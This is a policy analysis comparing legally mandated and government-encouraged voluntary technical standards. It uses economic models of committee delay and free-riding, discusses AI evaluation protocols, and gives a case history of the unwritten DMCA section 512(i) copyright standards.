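# Mandated and voluntary routes to technical standards, and what they mean for AI safety and evaluation

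## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A government can get an industry to adopt a common technical standard in two broad ways. It can pass a law that leaves the standard to a body of opposed interests and attaches a legal duty or benefit to the result. The US copyright law of 1998 did this for protective technology that copyright owners and online services were to agree on, and the EU AI Act relies in a similar way on European standards bodies. Or the government can ask firms to agree on a standard voluntarily, as the United States now does with AI. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies undertook to meet and "establish standards and best practices", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Most of the six are frontier developers, companies that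 train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Several laws of the first kind produced no standard, or produced one years late. Voluntary processes can also produce nothing, or a document that firms praise but don't follow. The record of those laws is therefore not enough to show that governments do better to ask for standards than to order them, and both routes should be judged by the same tests. Comparing them also requires defining some terms, because "voluntary" and "mandatory" each cover several quite different arrangements.

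### What a standard is and who writes it

A technical standard is a written specification of how to make a product, carry out a process or run a test, meant for repeated use by many parties. The definition in the US government's rules on standards, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119* (2016), covers dimensions, materials, performance, test methods, sampling procedures, terminology and packaging, but excludes codes of ethics and professional rules of personal conduct. A written procedure for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack would therefore count as a standard, but a company's published AI principles would not.

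A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards under published rules on participation and decision-making. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, standards are also written by national and regional bodies, businesses for their own use, consortia of businesses, and government departments. A specification can move from one of these to another. For example, Adobe released the PDF file format as a private standard in 1993 and decided in 2007 to submit it to ISO, and it became an international standard in 2008 (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*).

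An ISO standard starts as a proposal for a new work item, then passes through a working draft, a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft, according to WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*. Each round collects comments and objections, and can be slow. Voting on one draft guide, ISO/IEC's *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018), lasted sixteen weeks, from 23 November 2018 to 15 March 2019.

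A draft advances by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. The full definition, in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), also requires an effort to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, with a note that consensus "need not imply unanimity". The joint procedures of ISO/IEC require the resolution of substantial objections. In practice, one minor participant cannot block a text by continuing to object, but an important interest can if its objection is substantial. Someone, usually the committee's leadership, has to judge which interests are important and which objections are substantial.

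Under US policy in *Circular No. A-119*, a voluntary consensus standards body must also be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, give participants notice and time to object, and allow appeals on procedural grounds.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

The most direct way to make a standard mandatory is to cite it in law. A US agency can cite a privately written standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled federal rules. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. According to the federal body that studies agency procedure (ACUS, 2011), it has the same legal effect as setting out the whole text in the Code. *Circular No. A-119* requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The same rule covers government purchasing. If a standard appears only in a contract,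 only firms that want the contract have to follow it.

European law has a gentler option, the harmonised standard. European standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, a firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the law. A firm may instead try to show compliance another way.

A safe harbour protects those who meet a stated condition from liability, and that condition can be compliance with a standard. According to *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state laws, Texas gives AI developers and deployers an affirmative defence (one the defendant must prove to avoid liability) if they comply with the AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's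 measurement agency.

The remaining route runs through the courts and needs no legislation. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and lawyers offer industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care required. The classic decision is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Only one tug line supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault, reasoning that a whole trade can lag behind and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. New Jersey courts still instruct juries that they may find a breach if a manufacturer ignored a safety standard, but that compliance alone does not excuse the manufacturer.

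Sources disagree about how much legal weight complying with a standard carries for an AI company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law, and Fryc goes further, claiming that compliance with widely adopted standards can decide most strict liability cases over AI. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms and found that courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive and rarely treated non-compliance as sufficient by itself. They acknowledge that their sample is small, but a survey of decisions is better evidence than a few favourable citations. They also expect courts to be wary of AI standards, because these are arriving before engineers have settled norms or much experience of accidents. Lawfare, however, describes failure to meet safety-oriented standards as strong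 evidence of negligence. A firm therefore takes a legal risk by ignoring an applicable standard but gets only partial protection by following it.

### Between mandate and volunteering

A law can require people to negotiate a standard, require firms to use one, or both. Colorado's AI Act, in its original form, required only use. Deployers of AI systems had to run a risk management programme in line with the NIST framework, the ISO 42001 standard or another recognised framework. The two named documents already existed, so the duty did not depend on a new standard being written. California's law on frontier models requires developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards, but does not require them to use any.

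A multi-stakeholder mandate is a law that orders a technical standard agreed by groups with opposed interests, or makes a legal duty depend on one. If the law comes before the standard and the groups never agree, the duty may have nothing to refer to. Hurwitz and Lu think it is historically unusual for the law to come first, since standards more often become legally relevant once a technology has matured, though they call this an intuition.

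Much depends on the backstop, which is what legally happens if the parties do not agree or do not comply. Under a strong backstop, a regulator writes the rule itself by a fixed date. The backstop in *Circular No. A-119* is weak. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may write its own, use somebody else's or ask a standards body to start work on one, but it does not have to do any of these.

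Four arrangements lie between a full mandate and pure private initiative.

| Arrangement | Must the parties negotiate? | Must firms use the result? | If the talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered process, voluntary use | Yes | No | The law supplies no substitute |
| Ordered process with a backstop | Yes | Depends on the law | A regulator or other authority steps in |
| Voluntary process under threat of law | No | No | Legislators may act, or may not |
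| Voluntary process without threat | No | No | Nothing |

The arrangements in the bottom two rows can both produce what this report calls an encouraged voluntary standard, which a government promotes but no firm must follow.

### What encouragement consists of

The mildest form of promotion is bringing people together. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards office within NIST, brought foreign government evaluators and industry representatives to San Diego to look for shared practices in automated AI evaluation (NIST, 2026). Governments also draft documents themselves. In January 2026 CAISI released a first text on benchmark testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) followed in August with a four-stage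 method for building customised tests. NIST (2025) had earlier outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, intended to fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards.

Government testing is a further inducement, and it gives officials practice in the methods they hope to see standardised. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), CAISI evaluates models for general skills such as software engineering and mathematics, and for dangerous capabilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a separate programme that scores models on data their developers have not seen. Government purchasing instead gives firms a customer that prefers the standard.

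Legal benefits can go to users of a standard, as in Texas, or to the people who write it. Competitors who meet to agree on features of their products risk an antitrust suit. A US law of 2004 lowers that risk by exempting qualifying standards bodies from "per se" liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without asking whether it harmed competition. To qualify, a body needs open and balanced procedures. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute over AMTSO, an organisation concerned with testing anti-malware software, whose principal members included the security firm Symantec. AMTSO claimed the protection, and the Justice Department intervened to argue that the court should not dismiss the question of whether it qualified, because that was a question of fact. An AI evaluation body run by the companies whose models it tests could face the same question.

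Threats come last, and they vary widely in strength. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes the White House accord as suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. This is a weak threat because it gives no date and no condition that would trigger those laws and regulations.

### Four tests of success

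Suppose portable heaters cause too many house fires in some country, and manufacturers, insurers and fire services agree on a standard that requires a heater to switch itself off within five seconds of tipping over. We can ask four separate questions about the outcome.

- Did they write it? A finished, published text exists, or it does not.
- Did those it concerns adopt it? Say that manufacturers with 80% of sales announce that they will build to it.
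- Do they follow it in practice? An inspector buys 100 of their heaters, tips them over, and finds that 60 switch off in time.
- Is it effective in reducing the harm? Fires would have to fall by more than they would have fallen without the standard. They might not, even with perfect compliance, if most fires start when an upright heater stands too close to a curtain.

People who call a standard a success often mean only one of these. A list of signatures, for example, is evidence of adoption but not of anything that comes after it.

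The fourth test can also mislead. If the manufacturers who signed up have fewer fires than those who stayed out, the standard may have prevented fires, or the more careful firms may have been more likely to sign up. The second possibility is a selection effect, meaning a difference between a programme's members and non-members that existed before the members joined and that an observer mistakes for the programme's result.

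The heater's manufacturer has a stronger incentive to follow the standard for the plug than the one for the safety switch. A heater whose plug does not fit the country's sockets won't sell, so the manufacturer has every reason to follow the plug standard, whoever wrote it and whether or not any law requires it. The switch adds a few dollars to each heater, and much of the benefit goes to families and neighbours who never chose the product, so a manufacturer can save money by quietly leaving it out. Once enough people use a compatibility standard such as PDF, firms follow it with little enforcement, so the long success of such standards is poor evidence about safety standards. Following a safety standard can also benefit a firm, through customers' trust or a better position in court, and how far it does so will matter a good deal for AI.

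### What an AI evaluation protocol specifies

The technical standards most in demand for AI safety concern testing. An evaluation protocol is a written procedure for testing an AI system that specifies the tasks, the tools allowed, the number of attempts, the scoring and the reporting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the fullest recent government account of what a protocol should contain. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The paper's guidance is for outside evaluators running tests that software can score.

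An evaluator has to decide which test items to include and how to word the prompts. The evaluator also has to choose settings, such as how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers and whether its safeguards (the measures that make it refuse harmful requests) stay on. Models sometimes look up the answers online, so the evaluator must also decide whether to allow internet access. When another AI model grades the answers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants a sample of its grades checked against human judgement. Evaluators should keep full logs, record the exact model version and report statistical uncertainty.

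These choices can greatly change the same model's result. Suppose a model has a probability *p* = 0.2 of solving each task in a test on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores 20% on average. If a task counts as solved when any of *k* attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@k, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 89% for ten attempts. If at least three of five attempts must succeed, the expected score is about 6%. The 89% may be the relevant figure for judging whether an attacker with time to spare could get dangerous help, and the 6% for judging whether a business can rely on the model.

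A similar difficulty arises with elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Too little elicitation understates the model's abilities, while too much on the same questions inflates the score because the evaluator has tuned the prompts to the test. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator leaves untouched until the final run.

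On most of these points the Network lets evaluators choose, and asks them to document and justify their choice. Two laboratories could therefore follow its advice, test the same model and publish different numbers. The document is a guide to writing protocols, and a common protocol would have to fix the values. In January 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

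## Theory: why consensus bodies stall and when firms follow voluntary standards

In a consensus-based standards body, an important interest group can delay a draft by continuing to object. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how members use this power, mostly in bodies that write compatibility standards, which let different firms' products work together. Their usual model is the war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something by waiting and the first to give up concedes the prize to the other. A separate body of theory, mostly about pollution, deals with what happens when firms must decide whether to bear the cost of following an existing voluntary standard.

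### Delay as a war of attrition

Early theory was fairly favorable to committees. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared a committee with a market in which firms commit to a technology without talking to each other and hope that others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it performs better than the market even accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but any of them may also commit on its own, performs better still.

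To see where the delay comes from, suppose that two camps back different proposals and a standard needs both to agree. Once they agree, the camp whose proposal wins gets a benefit *W*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *L*. Until then, neither gets anything. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, so with *r* = 0.1 a benefit one year away is worth about 10% less than the same benefit today. The camps cannot compromise, and neither can pay the other to give way. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a draft of their 2012 article, explain that standards bodies discourage such payments because they could raise antitrust problems and could lead firms to submit weak proposals just to be bought off.

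Let *h* be the rate at which each camp gives way, so that over a short time *dt* it does so with probability *h dt*. A camp that waits a little longer may see the other side give way, which would bring it *W* instead of *L*. That chance is worth *h*(*W* − *L*) a year. Waiting also postpones the *L* it could have had at once, which costs *rL* a year. If the cost were higher than the gain, both camps would give way immediately, and then either could win by holding on for one more moment. If the gain were higher, neither would ever give way, and then there would be no gain from waiting. So in the symmetric equilibrium the two must balance:

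*h*(*W* − *L*) = *rL*, which gives *h* = *rL*/(*W* − *L*).

Since either camp can end the contest, it ends at the rate 2*h*, and the expected delay is 1/(2*h*) = (*W* − *L*)/(2*rL*).

With *r* = 0.1 a year and *W* = 100, a losing camp that only has to adjust its products slightly might still get *L* = 80. Each camp then gives way at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the expected delay is 1.25 years. If losing means an expensive redesign and *L* = 20, the rate drops to 0.025 a year and the expected delay is 20 years. The chance of still being deadlocked after three years is about 9% with *L* = 80 and 86% with *L* = 20.

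Farrell and Simcoe call the ratio (*W* − *L*)/*L* the vested interest, *v*. It is 0.25 when *L* = 80 and 4 when *L* = 20, and the expected delay is *v*/(2*r*). A firm's vested interest can come from patents, a head start in development, or products it has already sold.

The delay wipes out everything the camps stand to gain by fighting. At the start, each camp is indifferent between fighting and giving way, so the fight is worth exactly *L* to it, or 20 in the long contest. A coin toss on the first day would be worth 60 to each. Greater impatience doesn't make fighting worth more. Doubling *r* halves the expected delay but doubles the harm from each year of it, so the fight is still worth 20.

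More meetings don't help much either if members are mostly waiting for each other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe quote the IEC's 1994 annual report, which said the organisation had cut the time for approval and publication by 60%, while the time for preparation and technical development had stayed about the same. Adding members with rival proposals increases the expected delay, because all but one sponsor must give way.

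There is often another equilibrium, in which one camp never gives way, so the other gives way at once. Farrell and Simcoe think this is likely when everyone already regards one firm as the standard-setter, as computer companies may once have regarded IBM. Two evenly matched camps lack this quick way to settle.

### When a side prefers no standard

The argument so far assumes, as Farrell and Simcoe do explicitly, that both camps would rather have the other side's standard than none. This assumption suits compatibility standards but fits safety standards less well, because a firm can often sell its product without a safety standard.

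Suppose that going without a standard forever would be worth *S* to each camp, so that each receives *rS* a year until they agree. Each camp then loses only *r*(*L* − *S*) a year by waiting, and the rate of giving way becomes *h* = *r*(*L* − *S*)/(*W* − *L*). The table keeps *W* = 100 and *r* = 0.1.

| Benefit to the loser, *L* | Value of no standard, *S* | Rate of giving way, per camp per year | Expected delay |
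|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.25 years |
| 80 | 60 | 0.1 | 5 years |
| 20 | 0 | 0.025 | 20 years |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0125 | 40 years |
| 20 | 20 or more | 0 | No agreement |

A camp for which *S* is at least as large as *L* has no reason to give way, however long the talks last. If only one camp is in that position, the other may accept its terms immediately, and the standard will favour the camp that needed it less. If both camps are, they will not agree on a standard, even if both are reasonable and negotiate in good faith.

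Multi-stakeholder mandates are highly vulnerable to this problem. Legislators name opposed groups because they want a text that all of them can accept, but often one group would bear most of the cost of a standard while another would get most of the benefit. Ordering the first group to attend meetings does not change *S*.

### Deadlines, votes and defaults

A deadline changes the contest only through what happens when it passes. In the simplest case, a law ends the talks after three years and a regulator then picks one of the two proposals, each with equal probability. If *L* = 20 and the status quo brings no benefit, neither camp will give way before the deadline, because an even chance of 100 or 20 in three years is worth about 44 today, while giving way now is worth 20. The talks therefore last the full three years and look like a failure, but each camp does more than twice as well as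 in the open-ended contest.

If both camps know which proposal the regulator prefers, the favoured camp can wait, since 100 in three years is worth 74 today. The other camp will get 20 either way and would rather have it now. The two camps therefore settle at once on the terms they expect from the regulator. The result may look like an industry consensus even though the regulator's default determined its content.

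Deadlines are much less reliable if missing them doesn't trigger a decision. Suppose the law lets the project lapse if neither camp has given way by the end of the last day, leaving both with nothing. If both give way, they toss a coin. With *L* = 80, the chance that both hold out on that last day is about 1%. With *L* = 20 it is 44%, because holding out gains a camp much more if the other gives way. Farrell and Simcoe add that the threat of a lapse may not be credible, since the parties can start new talks the next day.

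Defaults matter most for a camp that is comfortable without a standard. Suppose the status quo is worth 30 to the camp and giving way is worth only 20, so it would never give way in open-ended talks. Then suppose a regulator will impose its own rule after three years, and that rule would be worth only 10 to the camp. If the other side won't budge, holding out means three more years of the status quo followed by the regulator's rule. Together these are worth about 15 today, so the camp does better by giving way. But if the rule is ten years off, holding out is worth about 23, and the camp holds out. With these numbers, the prospect of a regulator's rule makes the camp give way only if the rule will arrive within seven years.

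Voting rules instead reduce the number of camps that can block a text. ISO allows two-thirds of the participating members to approve a draft international standard, provided that every attempt is made to resolve negative votes. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, has also required two-thirds in favour, with no more than a quarter objecting. Neutral members can then hold the deciding votes in a divided committee. In the model, a neutral member who breaks the deadlock at the right time produces a better outcome than waiting would, even without knowing which proposal is better.

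The camp that loses a committee vote can ignore the resulting standard if it is voluntary, unlike a regulator's rule. Voting can therefore shorten a committee's work and help it pass the first of the four tests, a written text, while making the second, adoption, harder to pass.

### What delay can buy

Slow talks may also produce better standards. Farrell and Simcoe extend the model by giving each proposal a quality that only its sponsor knows, and by making both the winner's and the loser's benefit proportional to the quality of the winning proposal. The sponsor with the better proposal gains more by winning, so it holds out longer and its proposal becomes the standard. The delay postpones the benefits of having a standard, but it reveals which proposal is better when every sponsor would praise its own.

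Whether the contest is worthwhile depends on the strength of vested interest. An outsider who cannot observe quality should let it run only while the average quality of the proposals that might still be in play exceeds that of the weakest by more than the fraction *v*. With *L* = 80 the required margin is 25%, which seems easy enough to meet. With *L* = 20 it is 400%, so the average would have to be more than five times as good as the weakest. Once the margin is no longer met, the outsider should choose at random. So when vested interest is strong, the argument from quality supports only a short period of bargaining before someone steps in.

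The argument also assumes that sponsors hold out because their proposals are good. Farrell and Simcoe concede that firms may wait for other reasons. Small firms often want a standard more than large firms do, so a long contest may favour large firms' proposals.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) takes a more favourable view of delay because its model lets proposals improve during the talks. In each round, members may find better designs, and the member with the best one makes an offer that can include concessions to the others, such as cheaper patent licences. Some delay is efficient because it gives the committee a better standard. Delay becomes excessive only when members care whose design wins and the giver of a concession loses more than the receiver gains. Simcoe tested the model on records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards.

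On this account, the number of years a committee took is of little use in judging the delay without knowing whether its drafts improved over that time.

*Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell 1996) suggests several ways to shorten the talks, including early starts, different voting rules and the use of options. Early starts help because firms have not yet built products around rival designs, so they lose less by giving way, but the firms also know less at that stage. Farrell and Simcoe's example is the 32-bit internet address, an early standard whose designers did not anticipate how many addresses the world would want. A mandate with a short deadline runs the same risk, especially in a field as unsettled as AI evaluation.

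A committee that can't agree on one design can still finish its standard by including several as options. One committee on computer modems ended an impasse this way, by putting both rival protocols into its standard. Two products can conform to such a standard and still not work together. Similarly, the International Network's guidance on AI evaluation leaves many choices to the evaluator, so two evaluations could both follow it and still not be comparable. Counting such documents as standards will make a consensus process look more productive than it is.

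### When a firm joins a voluntary standard

Once a standard is finished, firms still have to choose to follow it. Economists usually explain that choice by the threat of something worse. In Segerson and Miceli (1998), *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, firms and regulators make agreements to pre-empt legislation. Political scientists call a similar idea the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the state's power to legislate whether or not industry agrees. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied industry self-regulation in European environmental policy and concluded that the threat of legislation makes firms willing to regulate themselves.

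The argument fits in one line. A firm joins if

*c* ≤ *pM* + *b*,

where *c* is the cost of complying with the voluntary standard, *M* is what a mandate would cost the firm, and *b* stands for the private benefits of joining. The remaining term, *p*, is the amount by which the firm's own refusal raises the chance of a mandate. It is easy to mistake *p* for the chance of a mandate as such. If a law is 70% likely whatever this firm does, *p* is zero and the threat gives it no reason to join.

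If *c* = 10, *M* = 30 and *b* = 2, then at *p* = 0.2 joining is worth 6 + 2 = 8, less than its cost of 10, and the firm stays out. At *p* = 0.3 joining is worth 9 + 2 = 11, and the firm joins. The firm switches at *p* = 8/30, or about 0.27, so a modest political change can decide whether it joins.

A mandate can cost firms more than a voluntary standard with the same aim because the voluntary standard may let them choose how to meet that aim. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) lists this flexibility as a possible advantage of voluntary agreements. The private benefits differ from firm to firm. For environmental agreements, *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017) mentions a lighter regulatory burden, new skills gained before competitors, and a reputation with customers. Where *b* alone exceeds *c*,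 as it usually does for a widely used compatibility standard, firms need no threat to adopt the standard.

A firm may, however, join and then secretly not comply, which gets it the benefits of membership without the cost of compliance. Suppose that it loses *pM* + *b* only if someone discovers the breach, which happens with probability *d*. It will then comply only if *c* ≤ *d*(*pM* + *b*). The firm that joined at *p* = 0.3 would comply if detection were certain. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, complying is worth 5.5 to it and costs 10, so it won't comply. The detection rate would have to be at least 91% for it to do so. Such a rate may be achievable for a standard that someone can check by testing the product, but it is much harder to reach for a promise about what a company does inside its own laboratory.

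### How free-riding shrinks the threat

The early models treated industry as a single firm, which always takes into account the full effect of refusing a voluntary standard. In an actual industry, a mandate usually applies to every firm, so they all benefit if it is avoided. Each firm would therefore like the others to pay for avoiding it.

Suppose that a voluntary scheme's failure would raise the chance of a mandate by 0.6, and that each firm's refusal accounts for an equal share. With two firms, *p* = 0.3 and both join, but with three, *p* falls to 0.2 and none joins. With six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, *p* = 0.1 and joining is worth 5, half its cost. All six would be better off if they all joined, since each would pay a net 8 to avoid an expected loss of 18, but each does better by staying out whatever the others do.

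This result depends on the threat growing smoothly with each refusal. Legislators may instead look for a critical mass, say four members out of six. If exactly four have joined, any departure would restore the full 0.6, so membership is worth 18 + 2 = 20 to each of them. All four stay, and the other two free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a similar conclusion in a model of an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a common target. They found that a sub-group of firms has an incentive to take part even though others free-ride.

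A worse outcome, in which nobody joins, is also possible with the same numbers, because a lone member would pay 10 for a private benefit of 2 and change nothing else. A government can help here just by convening the firms, because if it gets four of them to commit on the same day, none has to go first.

### Weak threats, capture and threats that backfire

The joining condition also limits how demanding a voluntary standard can be, because this firm will not join if the standard costs it more than *pM* + *b*. That maximum is 11 when *p* = 0.3, 8 when *p* = 0.2, and 2 when there is no threat. Every firm might therefore join a standard that requires little more than they would have done anyway, so high adoption is a poor sign of effectiveness.

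*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) questions whether a serious threat usually exists. Earlier work treated voluntary agreements as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax infeasible. If so, a government's choice of a voluntary scheme is some evidence that *p* is low. The White House accord hinted at legislation but set no date, which gives little reason to think *p* was higher in that case.

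Capture, where the firms that a rule should restrain come to control its content, makes matters worse. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a medium-to-large user company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, and firms that contribute technology may spend far more. The members who find this worthwhile tend to be those with the most at stake, and they share an interest in raising their own returns at the expense of those who don't take part. The paper also describes a model by the economists Lerner and Tirole in which a technology's sponsor chooses the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade users.

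Capture can then make the threat of legislation ineffective. If legislators check only whether a standard exists, one that costs firms 3 prevents legislation as well as one that costs them 10, so the firms will write the cheaper one.

A mandate would not necessarily do better. *Four Paths to Compatibility* warns that governments that set technical standards can also be captured, lack expertise, and lock everyone into the technology they choose. A regulator that depends on industry for its knowledge of AI testing could produce a binding standard as weak as a voluntary one and harder to replace.

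*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) challenges the threat argument most directly. It describes a European committee that had nearly finished a freight container standard when the European Commission hinted in 2003 that it might make compliance compulsory. The consensus then collapsed. Firms that had ignored the work now had a reason to take part, because they might have to comply with the standard. In the war of attrition, the threat added new camps with much to lose. It also gave them new places to object, since legislation needed the consent of the European Parliament and the member states.

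Meyer studies only one case, and the committee had reached its preliminary agreement in 1997, so the project may have been in trouble before the Commission intervened. His general point is still persuasive. Firms want different things from the state, and some welcome a law that burdens their competitors more than it burdens them. For such a firm, *M* is negative, and the threat of a mandate gives it a reason to let the voluntary talks fail.

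He also argues that self-regulation succeeds only where a small group of like-minded firms writes the standard. If he is right, a government must choose between an open, balanced procedure, which protects against capture but admits parties who can block a standard, and a closed group, which may finish quickly because nobody who would object is present.

I think the threat argument survives this in a narrower form.

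A credible threat gives firms a reason to follow an existing standard. It is less certain to help opposed parties write a new one, unless it comes with a default that takes effect whether or not they agree.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The two models lead to several expectations about the historical record, and some of the objections to them lead to contrary ones.

- Talks should last longer where the losing side has more to lose. If committees with little at stake are just as slow, the cause is more likely procedure or technical difficulty.
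- A law that orders agreement but supplies no default should produce nothing when an important party is content without a standard. Similar laws with an early and credible default should end in either an agreement or a regulator's rule.
- If delay buys quality, late standards should be visibly better than their first drafts, and firms should adopt them more readily than standards written in a hurry.
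- Firms should join voluntary schemes, and tighten their own practices, as legislation comes closer, then slacken when it recedes. On Meyer's argument, a threat made while the text is still open should instead bring in new objectors and slow the work down.
- Compliance should be better in industries with few firms and for commitments that outsiders can check. Where checking is hard, signatures should run well ahead of conduct.
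- Under a weak threat, members should perform about as well as similar firms that never joined, once researchers have allowed for selection effects. A clear improvement among members without any threat would mean that private benefits matter more than the threat argument supposes.

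## Case history: the copyright standards that US law foresaw and nobody wrote

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made a valuable legal protection for online services depend partly on technical standards that did not exist yet. Congress expected copyright owners and the services to write the standards together, but by the end of 2022 they had not agreed on any. The provision, section 512(i) of the copyright statute, is a good first test of the theory because one side had reason to be content without a standard.

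### What section 512(i) requires

In the 1990s, a company that hosted or transmitted other people's files could not be sure when a court would hold it liable for its users' copyright infringement, and the damages could have crippled it. Section 512 offers four safe harbours, for services that transmit material, cache it, host it or link to it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2022). A service that qualifies owes copyright owners no money for its users' infringements, though a court can still issue limited orders against it.

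Every service that wants this protection must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It must also accommodate, and not interfere with, "standard technical measures". These are measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works, and they qualify only if they meet all of these requirements:

- Copyright owners and service providers developed the measure by "broad consensus" in an "open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry standards process".
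- Anyone can obtain it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- It does not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems or networks.

If photographers and image-sharing sites agreed on a format for recording the owner's name inside every image file, a site that stripped out the names could lose its safe harbour. Photographers could then seek damages from the site for pictures its users had copied. But if the format's inventor licensed it only to large picture agencies, the format would not be a standard technical measure, and section 512(i) would not protect it.

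Copyright owners and services disagree about what "accommodate" means. Several owners' groups think it obliges a service to install the measure. The Copyright Office thinks a service need only make it possible for owners to use the measure and not hinder them. Under another clause of section 512, a service need not monitor its users to keep the safe harbour, "except to the extent consistent with a standard technical measure". A cautious lawyer could read that to mean that agreeing to a standard might require some monitoring.

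### Whether this is a mandate

The committees that drafted the law "strongly urge[d]" the parties to begin voluntary talks "expeditiously", and suggested that they use existing standards bodies or form ad hoc groups. But the statute did not make anyone responsible for calling the first meeting, set a deadline, or provide a default if the parties failed to agree. It also did not name anyone to decide whether a measure qualified, so a service might find out only after a copyright owner had sued it.

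Section 512(i) is still a multi-stakeholder mandate, but a weak one. Nobody has to negotiate, and a service can decline the safe harbour if it is willing to risk damages. The record of Section 512(i) is therefore good evidence about duties that take effect only after a voluntary agreement, but much weaker evidence about laws that order the parties to meet and let a regulator step in.

The congressional committee reports cited a successful model, the copy protection on DVDs, which the film and consumer electronics industries had agreed on in 1995. *The (Im)possibility of "Standard Technical Measures" for UGC Websites* (Gallo, 2011), a law-review note on sites that carry user-generated content (UGC), describes the standard as an encryption method, the Content Scramble System, which a non-profit corporation licensed to makers of players and discs. The corporation was formed under a 1993 law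 that gave such bodies some protection from antitrust suits, so the government had encouraged this voluntary standard too. According to Gallo, the industries later accepted the standard widely.

The comparison with websites was poor, however. As the Copyright Office points out in a footnote, the film industry owned major patents on DVD players, which forced the other companies to negotiate. Copyright owners had no similar hold over a search engine or a video site.

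A 2002 bill proposed a stronger mandate. According to Gallo, it would have given technology companies, copyright holders and consumer groups twelve months to agree on standard technical measures. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, would then have issued rules requiring those measures in every digital media device, arguably including ordinary computers. The bill never became law, so we don't know whether the deadline would have produced an agreement. Opponents might prefer a weak mandate to one that covers so many devices.

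### What the 2022 inquiries found

In a 2020 report the Copyright Office found that "not a single technology" had become a standard technical measure. The courts had not identified one either. In 2007 a federal court in Pennsylvania suggested, but only in passing, that robots.txt might qualify. This file lists the parts of a website that automated programs should not visit, and its designers had probably not meant it to protect copyright.

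In June 2021 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy, who led the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, asked the U.S. Copyright Office to find out what was blocking agreement. The Office ran two inquiries, and the one on section 512(i) drew 57 comments. The other, on measures companies were already using voluntarily, drew over 6,000 comments and more than 40 statements of interest in taking part, according to a second letter (U.S. Copyright Office, 2022). For that inquiry, the Office held public sessions in February and October 2022, with six moderated discussions and six office hours in between. Film studios, record labels, technology companies, libraries, start-ups and individual artists took part or sent comments.

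The participants agreed that different works and services need different tools, that records of who owns a work are useful, and that the Office should keep bringing people together. They disagreed about most of what a standard would have to settle:

- Start-ups wanted lighter expectations for small services, while the Motion Picture Association argued that any site with too much infringement to review by hand should use a technical measure, whatever its size.
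- Some copyright owners wanted services to disclose more about how their tools work. Several services replied that disclosure would help pirates evade them.
- Nobody could settle on an acceptable error rate.
- Supporters of official recognition for particular measures expected it to widen access to them. Opponents expected it to freeze the technology and favour some suppliers over others.

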